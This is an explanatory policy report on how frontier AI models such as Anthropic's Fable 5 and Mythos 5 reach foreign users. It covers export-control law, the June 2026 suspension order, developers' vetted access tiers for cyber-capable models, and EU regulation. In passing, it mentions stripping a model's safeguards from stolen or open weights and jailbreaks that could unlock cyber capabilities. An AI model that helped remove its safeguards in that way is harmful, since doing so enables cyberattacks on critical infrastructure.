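# Exporting Frontier AI Models to Allied Countries: Access Decisions, Export Controls and National-Security Review

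## How frontier models reach users in other countries

Exporting a frontier AI model means letting people or organizations abroad use it, or giving them a copy. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write and repair software, analyze documents, answer questions in most fields and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies build such models, and they have customers all over the world. Most are American, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Until recently, a bank in Frankfurt could usually buy access on much the same terms as a bank in Chicago, without any government's permission. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which made buying access from abroad a question of export law and national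 security.

A trained model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of the US Congress, defines weights as numbers that make the results of some operations inside the model count for more than others. Training sets the weights and is the expensive part. Copying them afterwards is no harder than copying any other large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent. Just Security, an online journal of national-security law, lists what an adversary could do with the weights: run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competing system. Someone who only sends the model questions and reads the answers cannot do any of these things. The answers can still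 be sensitive, and Just Security argues that the debate over chips and weights has largely overlooked them.

### Four routes across a border

The most complete way to export a model is to send its weights. A developer might do this privately, for a foreign ministry that wants to run the model on a network with no internet connection, or publicly, by posting the file for anyone to download (an "open-weight" release). The developer can later stop supplying updates or sue for breach of contract, but only the recipient can switch off its copy. The safeguards, meaning the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, are not secure either. *Locked Down*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, treats the worry that recipients will train the safeguards out of an open model as the easiest argument for a security hawk to make. Open-weight models are still a large part of the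 international trade in AI, and many of them are Chinese. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests on to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, but the shift is big enough to matter to anyone who hopes to control AI by withholding American models.

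A developer can also place the weights in a foreign data center and keep running the model itself. It may do this to give local customers faster responses, or to serve customers whose own laws require them to keep data in the country. The weights have then crossed the border, but the developer, or the cloud company working for it, still holds them and can shut the model down from its home country. However, the data center is subject to the host country's law. Its operator or the host government can cut the power, and a thief with access to the machines could try to take the weights. Leicht expects security officials to raise these risks soon, and imagines them asking what happens to models on "your janky data centres".

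Most foreign users have hosted access, which means they use the model over the internet while its weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. A person types a question into a web page, or a company's software sends one through an API, a channel by which one program calls on another. The model runs on the server, and only its answer is sent back. Anthropic distributed its Mythos Preview model this way to selected organizations in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page that describes the program, participants could reach the model through Anthropic's own API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

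With hosted access, the developer keeps control and can close one account, block a country or turn the model off for everyone. This can happen quickly. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and it announced the same day that it was removing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users. Cloud partners can also control access. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the suspended models through a managed service or a secondary platform. Hosted access can also be combined with storing the weights abroad, so a user in Frankfurt may be using weights in Virginia or in Frankfurt itself, and will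 rarely know which. Keeping the weights at home doesn't protect everything in them, because a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

The last route is use by foreign persons inside the United States. For example, a Canadian engineer at a bank in New York might use the bank's coding assistant, which passes requests to a frontier model on a server in Oregon. Although nothing leaves the country, US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person, or any entity not organized under US law. The developer holds the weights in the United States and can close the bank's account, but only the bank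 is likely to know which employees are foreign, so it is better placed to block them individually. Greenberg Traurig points out that the engineer need not log in to the model, since an internal tool or autonomous agent may send the request on the engineer's behalf. Sorting users by nationality under these conditions is slow, and Anthropic did not attempt it on June 12, when it cut off access for all users, including Americans.

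A developer's foreign employees are a special case of this route. Some may work directly on the weights, which gives them far more access than any customer has. The June 12 order expressly included Anthropic's foreign staff.

### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that forbids people to send certain things abroad without government permission, called a license. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the country it is going to, who will receive it, and what the recipient plans to do with it. Mondaq's *Overview & Structure of U.S. Export Controls* lists much the same factors. Small differences in any of them can change whether a license is needed. In January 2026, for example, the United States eased its rules for some civil drones that can stay in the air for less than an hour.

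An export can be illegal because of who receives it, as the case of the American company Cadence Design Systems shows. Cadence sold chip-design software to a Chinese customer that, according to US officials, was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. That university is on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign parties that face special export restrictions. Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting without a license and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The case is relevant to AI because much of what Cadence exported was software.

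The American export rules for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), which does policy research for Congress, the act gave the president a standing power to control such exports for national security and foreign policy reasons without first declaring an emergency. The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover commercial goods, dual-use items and less sensitive military items. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, says Congress passed ECRA partly to give the EAR a permanent legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the EAR. It keeps the Commerce Control List of controlled items, decides on licenses with input from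 the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and investigates violations.

BIS often states in advance how it will treat applications of a given kind. An exporter can expect a license under a "presumption of approval" and a refusal under a "presumption of denial". In between is case-by-case review, which BIS began applying to some advanced AI chips in January 2026. After an item leaves the United States, a license may still be necessary to send it from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or to transfer it to a new holder within the same country. These controls apply even to items in a close ally such as South Korea. Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, moved some assembly and testing there after one of its customers was added to the Entity List. According to BIS, it then shipped the equipment onward without a license. In February 2026, the company and its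 Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million.

Model weights fit this scheme fairly well because they are a file sent to a particular place and recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them to the EAR in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through what is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to export, reexport or transfer the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration dropped the policy two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS promised a replacement and told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. GAO noted in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, and Miller & Chevalier found it still in the Code of Federal Regulations that summer.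 Hosted access fits the scheme less well because the user receives answers while the model stays where it was.

### Why software flaws made access a security question

For years the argument over AI exports was mostly about chips. It moved to the models because of their skill at finding mistakes in software. Nearly every large program contains flaws that an attacker could use to break in. The most valuable are "zero-days", which the program's maintainers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. Finding them used to take scarce experts a long time. Anthropic said at the launch of Project Glasswing in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had already found thousands, though it had not built the model for that purpose. Anthropic says a general model that can deeply understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its weak points, which suggests that a developer cannot easily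 remove the dangerous skill without losing the useful one.

A model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them, so Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organizations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's own figures in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step cyber-attacks.

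The same software runs everywhere, so a power company or hospital abroad needs to find its flaws before attackers do as much as an American one does. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners in the program, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. But each additional user also adds to the risk of misuse or theft. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and therefore wanted to equip defenders quickly. It also wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it considered strong enough.

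By then the US government had begun to treat the most capable models as a security matter in their own right. On the day of the Glasswing expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category of "covered frontier model", based on a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a voluntary arrangement for showing such models to the government early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this to how governments already handle sensors, lasers and avionics, which are ordinary products with military uses. Ten days after the order, the government imposed mandatory controls in what Greenberg Traurig calls the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *Gatekeeping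 the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the two steps together as a sign that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics.

### Chronology

- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with its license requirement for the weights of the most advanced models.
- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it.
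- April 2026: Anthropic launches Project Glasswing and gives selected organizations hosted access to Mythos Preview.
- June 2, 2026: Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations, in more than 15 countries.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 9, 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.
- June 12, 2026: The US government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off worldwide.
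- June 27, 2026: Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, report a first easing of the order.
- June 30, 2026: The Commerce Department withdraws the controls, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.
- July 1, 2026: Fable 5 is back worldwide, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports.
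- August 2026: The White House completes its voluntary framework for testing frontier models but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- September 25, 2026: Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Washington wants to examine new American models before British government testers do.
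- October 11, 2026: The Telegraph reports that Washington has dropped that request, in an account relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
- October 13, 2026: Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, finds the US framework still unpublished, and its effect on sharing models with foreign governments still unclear.

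## How developers choose which countries and organizations get access

Until the June order, developers set most of the limits on who abroad could use American frontier models. Developers choose which countries to serve, refuse some customers because of who owns them, and block the most dangerous abilities for almost all remaining customers. An organization that needs the blocked abilities must apply for them, prove its identity and protect its accounts against theft.

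### Countries and owners

Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the places they serve. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* both included all 27 members of the European Union, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia and Ukraine. Both left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Both also included countries that are not American allies, such as Iraq, Pakistan and Vietnam. OpenAI served about a dozen countries missing from Anthropic's list, among them Ethiopia, Myanmar and Sudan. Neither company explains why individual countries are on its list, and OpenAI doesn't list the countries it excludes. According to OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories*, a help page for API customers, any place not on the list is unsupported, and the company may block accounts used there.

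Restrictions based only on a customer's location are easy to get around, because a Chinese company can open an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. To close this gap, Anthropic announced a new rule in September 2025 in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The rule bars organizations controlled through ownership by a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever they operate, including companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such a country. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad can't easily resist that pressure. It also worried that these customers would use distillation to build competing models. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the rule could affect companies including ByteDance,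 Tencent and Alibaba.

The 50 percent figure is only one example of control, so other arrangements could also count. If a Shanghai company owns all of a Singapore company, which owns 60 percent of a German one, Anthropic will serve neither subsidiary. A Chinese investor that holds 30 percent of the German company but appoints most of its board is a harder case, because the stake is below the threshold but the investor has the control that worries Anthropic. The announcement gives no method for deciding such cases or for tracing owners who hide behind several layers of companies.

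### Abilities that need approval

A company in a supported country, with acceptable owners, can buy the ordinary version of a model, which refuses some kinds of work. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model, but the company lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If a Fable 5 user asked for high-risk help with cybersecurity or biology, the system sent the request to another model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Anthropic said the safeguards intervened in under 5 percent of sessions. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that they would also catch some legitimate security work.

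OpenAI has three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in a widely used piece of web software. When a user asked for working attack code, the default GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool for finding vulnerable systems instead. A user approved for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program got the attack code and a dummy server to try it on, but couldn't get help running the attack against a live website. That required GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with a smaller group for authorized break-in tests.

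OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and that the model was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The main benefit for customers at the top access level is therefore help with requests that GPT-5.5 would refuse. With fewer refusals, preventing misuse depends more on which customers OpenAI chooses. The company also monitors use and limits each customer to approved purposes.

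The companies' published entry conditions are modest. OpenAI vets each applicant. From June 1, 2026, it required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on extra account security that protects against phishing. Organizations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems had equivalent protection. To verify an organization, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and business registration number, and asks its representative for a government photo ID and sometimes a selfie. These checks confirm that a company exists and that a real person is acting for it, but they reveal little about whether its employees will misuse the model.

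### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of a developer choosing foreign recipients one by one. In April 2026, Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The launch partners agreed to use the model only for defense, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*.

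Almost all of these organizations were American. The first known exception was Britain's AI Security Institute. In mid-April, Anthropic's regional head, Pip White, said that British financial institutions would have the model within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). None publicly confirmed receiving it. In June, the telecoms company BT became the first British firm to join publicly, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

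On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It said that each would have to meet its security requirements before getting access, but did not publish those requirements. According to Anthropic, a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. It put the number of people at risk at more than 100 million for most partners, not all, so that figure was not a minimum for entry. Anthropic also wanted partners in industries that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organizations depend on. Including vendors spreads the benefit efficiently, because a vendor that fixes its product protects every customer that installs the update, even in countries without a partner.

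Anthropic did not name the countries. The press did, in the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Citing a person familiar with the matter, the newspaper listed Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. It also named companies:

- the American identity-management firm Okta
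- Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom in South Korea
- the financial-market groups Euroclear, Swift and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange

NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were on the newspaper's list too.

Official confirmation was incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that it welcomed the project's extension to Australia's government and companies. Anthropic confirmed to the same publication that Australian organizations would get access but wouldn't say which. India's participants were few and undisclosed, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Organizations could also be listed before they had access. The European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos at the start of July and didn't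 confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5 until September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

The US government had some part in the June expansion, but the extent of its role is unclear. Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the government. That could mean officials approved each recipient, advised on particular countries or only received briefings. Anthropic used similar wording a week later, when it said it would deploy Mythos 5 through Glasswing "in collaboration with the US government".

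Three days after that, the June 12 order halted access to the program's newest model for everyone. American organizations regained access first, on June 26, when the government cleared more than 100 US companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). After the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic and the administration continued Glasswing together, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Since then, a foreign partner's access has therefore depended on both the US government and Anthropic.

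Anthropic has since added other ways to use Mythos 5. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) distinguished between using a model directly and receiving particular results from it. Someone who receives only a list of suggested repairs has much less opportunity to steer the model toward an attack than someone who can type anything into it. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan code they own with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, without letting them talk to the model. It also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. Direct access through Glasswing continued to grow, with the US government still involved, for organizations that protect important infrastructure and met what Anthropic called "strict security control requirements".

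By October, security teams could apply for direct access through a standing scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It has three tiers and covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and less restricted models. Anthropic says API and Enterprise customers can apply for any tier, while customers on smaller plans can apply only for the Defense Access tier.

In November, Anthropic added a newer model, which it now offers to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. Users must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. Some customers who already have an exemption can keep it, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.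 The data-retention requirement matters to foreign agencies and infrastructure companies because they may send the model the code of critical systems and may get back a list of unrepaired flaws.

### OpenAI's offer to Europe

On May 11, 2026, OpenAI offered the European Union as a whole access to GPT-5.5-Cyber through OpenAI for Countries, its program for working with governments, run by the former British finance minister George Osborne. The offer extended to businesses, national governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies, including the office that oversees AI. The Commission welcomed the offer and contrasted it with the position of Anthropic, which the Commission had met four or five times without beginning talks on access, according to Tolomia. By July 1, the Commission said it had GPT-5.5-Cyber.

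Despite a political agreement with Brussels, OpenAI was still limiting the preview to vetted cybersecurity teams. Many companies use the more restricted GPT-5.5 instead, and TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* names Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and Telefónica among those that already had it. OpenAI's approach differs from Glasswing mainly in its starting point. OpenAI began with a group of governments and worked down to organizations, while Anthropic began with software whose failure would hurt the most people and then looked at who maintained it, which led mostly to American companies.

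OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be more generous with access, since it was the second company to announce a powerful cyber model. LaCasse observed in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that competitors were positioning themselves as alternatives while Europe's access to Anthropic's model was uncertain.

### The law of the receiving country

A developer that serves customers in a country usually has to comply with that country's regulations, and the EU AI Act is the most important example. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company and its servers are in the United States. The developer must keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build products on the model. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for serious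 dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, for which it may request access through an API or to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which may be far more than it earns from a restricted cyber model in Europe.

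These powers can affect the access decision before the Commission uses them. A developer might release a model in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all, if it isn't ready to meet the duties. Anthropic cites legal and regulatory risk as a reason for not serving some regions. Limiting a model to a few vetted customers probably doesn't avoid the Act, which covers any supply for use in the EU in the course of business, paid or free. OpenAI has chosen to cooperate, and in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) it pointed to its endorsement of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and presented its cyber access program as an example of governance in line with the EU's approach.

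The Commission also wants to use these models. When OpenAI offered it access in May, the Commission said that access would help it follow the model's deployment and address security concerns, which is close to what a regulator would want. According to OpenAI, the Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI calls for secure access to advanced systems. The Commission may therefore later investigate or fine a developer that has given it a model for defense.

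The hardest situation would be a conflict between two governments. If the European Commission demanded access to a model to evaluate it and the US government forbade Anthropic to provide it, Anthropic could not obey both, and the safest course would be to stop offering the model in Europe. Nothing suggests that the Commission would give way to avoid this. Axios reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in July, about a planned technology dialogue with the United States, that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

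### An example: Dutch water software

A hypothetical company in Utrecht makes control software for water utilities. Its programs open valves and set chemical doses in the water supply of 9 million people in the Netherlands and Belgium. A Dutch family owns 70 percent of the company and a Chinese equipment maker owns 30 percent. The company wants to find the flaws in its code before an attacker does.

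The Netherlands is on both developers' lists, so the company can buy ordinary access. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company's contract would be with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, as it is for all customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Chinese stake is below 50 percent, but Anthropic could still object if the investor had special rights that gave it control. If the family sold another 21 percent to the same investor, the company would lose access to every Claude model, including those available to the general public.

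The company can run a basic search without joining Glasswing. With an Enterprise plan, it can scan its own code through Claude Security and have its engineers review the suggested repairs. If the scan finds a flaw that might let an outsider change the chemical dose, the engineers will want to check whether the danger is real by trying the attack on a copy of the system. An ordinary model may refuse to help with this, so they would apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Trusted Access program. To test the defenses of a working utility, they would need the utility's authorization and probably a more permissive model such as GPT-5.5-Cyber.

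The company has a fairly good case for joining Glasswing itself. It is a vendor in a sector that Anthropic wanted to add, its country reportedly already has partners, and many utilities depend on its code. Nine million people is far below 100 million, but 100 million was never a minimum. An attacker who could alter the water supply of nine million people could cause a catastrophe, and that potential for catastrophe was the condition all partners shared. However, the company can't tell in advance whether it meets the security requirements, and the US government might have a view on its Chinese shareholder. The company would also have to ask its customers whether Anthropic may store details of their systems for 30 days.

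So the company could get useful results quickly and could probably get help with testing after some paperwork. Its chance of joining Glasswing would depend on judgments it can't see.

### Should a company make this choice?

The best argument for letting the developer choose is that nobody else was ready to in April 2026. Anthropic had the model and knew what it could do. Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary early testing by the government, came two months later. If Anthropic had waited for a government to draw up a list, the organizations that maintain the world's most widely used software would have lost weeks of repair work. A developer can also monitor how customers use a hosted model and cut off those who misuse it, which few governments could do without the developer's help.

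Anthropic has also turned away customers at its own expense. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) notes that the ownership rule would affect the company's revenue. This is some evidence that security concerns drive its choices, but Anthropic also had a business reason for the rule, which makes distillation harder for Chinese competitors.

The first objection to selective access is the power it gives the developer. Axios argues that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell protection to businesses around the world, so a European competitor without Mythos had to compete against them with a weaker tool, however good its engineers were. Anthropic's August decision to put Mythos 5 into partners' products helps many more defenders,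 but it also gives those partners something to sell that their competitors may not have.

Axios also reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favors organizations with contacts in San Francisco over those with the greatest need. A municipal water company in Portugal, for example, is unlikely to have many such contacts. Anthropic expanded access one day after filing to sell shares to the public. The timing is weak evidence that the share sale prompted the expansion, since the company had been working on it for weeks, but a list of banks, chipmakers and governments eager for its product may have helped the sale. Axios describes selective access as the best of both worlds for developers, who can keep dangerous abilities away from attackers and still charge for them.

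Osborne, whose job is to bring OpenAI's models to governments, has argued that AI developers alone should not decide what is safe. He was pitching OpenAI to Europe at the time, so his opinion is hardly neutral, but it is still significant because OpenAI makes these decisions itself.

Secrecy is a more serious problem than profit. Anthropic hasn't published the security requirements for Glasswing, the number of organizations it refused or the countries they came from, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the partners whose protection would help the most people. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep the partners' names private, since a published list would show attackers where to look, but those reasons don't apply to the criteria or to a count of refusals by country.

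The developer's claim to decide alone was strongest in the first weeks and has weakened since. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion. At that scale, access begins to resemble a public utility more than a pilot project. The Cyber Verification Program is an improvement because organizations can apply instead of waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still judges the applications. It would lose little by publishing its requirements and letting an independent body hear complaints from rejected applicants. Foreign applicants would gain the most, since they have no vote in the country whose government can overrule the decision.

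## Whether using a model from abroad counts as an export

The US government can overrule a developer's choice of foreign customers only if a law gives it the power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its power over exports. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Commerce applied laws about transferring technology to people who were only using it. Sending a model's weights abroad is plainly an export, and a few of a model's answers may be exports because of what they contain. Ordinary use of a model on an American server probably isn't an export under the current rules, but no court has decided the question.

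### Weights, answers and access

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things that Commerce might have wanted to control: the model's weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any access to the running model. A rule about weights would hardly affect customers of a hosted model, who never receive the weights, but it would affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who would have to fix whatever problem worried the government. A rule about dangerous content would affect someone who asks for attack code but not someone who asks for a translation. A rule about access would affect every foreign user, whatever they ask for.

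Anthropic understood the June order as a rule about access. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order required a license for sending the models out of the United States and for the "release of the model" to a foreign national. Both terms come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so whether the order lawfully covers a customer who only types questions depends on whether typing questions counts as sending the model abroad or releasing it.

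### How the regulations define exports and releases

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" in any manner. This includes shipping a machine in a container and sending a file by email. The definition also includes deemed exports, meaning "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada.

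In the EAR, "technology" means information needed to do things like develop or use an item the regulations cover. The plans for a chip-making machine are technology, but the machine itself isn't. Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it, and object code is the version a computer runs, which people can barely read. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. A company in Boston can therefore give a Chinese engineer in its office a working copy of a program without making a deemed export, as long as the engineer doesn't get the source code. Emailing the same copy to Shanghai is an export, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States.

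BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) describes two ways to release technology. A foreign person can inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or someone can pass technology or source code to a foreign person in speech or writing. When BIS adopted these definitions, it explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't a release because it reveals nothing (Harvard Law Review discusses both statements). For example, a German visitor who walks through an American factory has not received the plans in its locked cabinet. Giving the visitor the key is riskier, because an act that causes a release through "access information", such as a password, needs the same permission as an export of the technology itself.

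Some software falls outside the EAR because it is already public. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception, in section 734.7. The exception fits an open-weight model well, since anyone can download the file. It fits Fable 5 less well, because the public could use the model but never had a copy, and it hardly fits Mythos 5, which only a small group could use. But the exception helps Anthropic more if the government argues that letting people use a model counts as releasing it, because Anthropic could then answer that it had released Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, three days before the order.

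### BIS and cloud services

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note by the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software. If an American company runs a program on a server in the United States and lets people abroad use it over the internet, there is no export, as long as the users can't download the program and don't receive code, a license key or controlled technology.

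A hosted frontier model appears to meet these conditions. The Frankfurt bank described earlier can't download Claude, for example. Only the condition about controlled technology is in doubt, because a model, unlike an accounting program, might include such technology in what it writes.

These opinions are BIS's own reading of its rules, and BIS can revise them. It has begun to change its reading for chips. In 2025, it warned that giving others access to advanced chips for training AI could require a license if the work might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries, as Baker McKenzie (2026) recounts. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went further in November 2026. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows that the center will supply large amounts of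 computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is there.

Under the November rule, the export is still the shipment of the chip, not its remote use, but BIS restricts shipments made for the purpose of remote use by a Chinese company. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on the cloud without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-center arrangements as contestable.

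BIS could use the same method for models whose weights go to a foreign data center. For example, it could allow the weights to go to Japan on condition that the operator doesn't serve certain customers. The method is much less useful for a model that stays in Virginia, because BIS has no shipment to attach a condition to.

### The government's argument

Commerce never had to defend its reading of the law in court. Its best argument would probably run like this:

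1. A frontier model is controlled technology.
2. Using the model releases that technology to the user.
3. Use by a foreign person is therefore an export, and Commerce can require a license for it.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model has the mix of civilian and military uses that they exist to control. If officials thought that a jailbreak could give foreign users cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export first and argue about the technical facts afterwards. Loveless has a good point about speed, since nobody can recall an attack tool after a hostile user has copied it, but the point assumes that there was a deemed export to stop.

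#### Is the model controlled technology?

The weights are probably technology in the legal sense, but BIS has no entry for them on its list of controlled items. It added its only such entry with the AI Diffusion Rule and removed that entry in November 2026. In June, Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a license requirement on one company without changing the list. BIS had often sent such letters about chips for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no precedent for one this broad. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national in the world.

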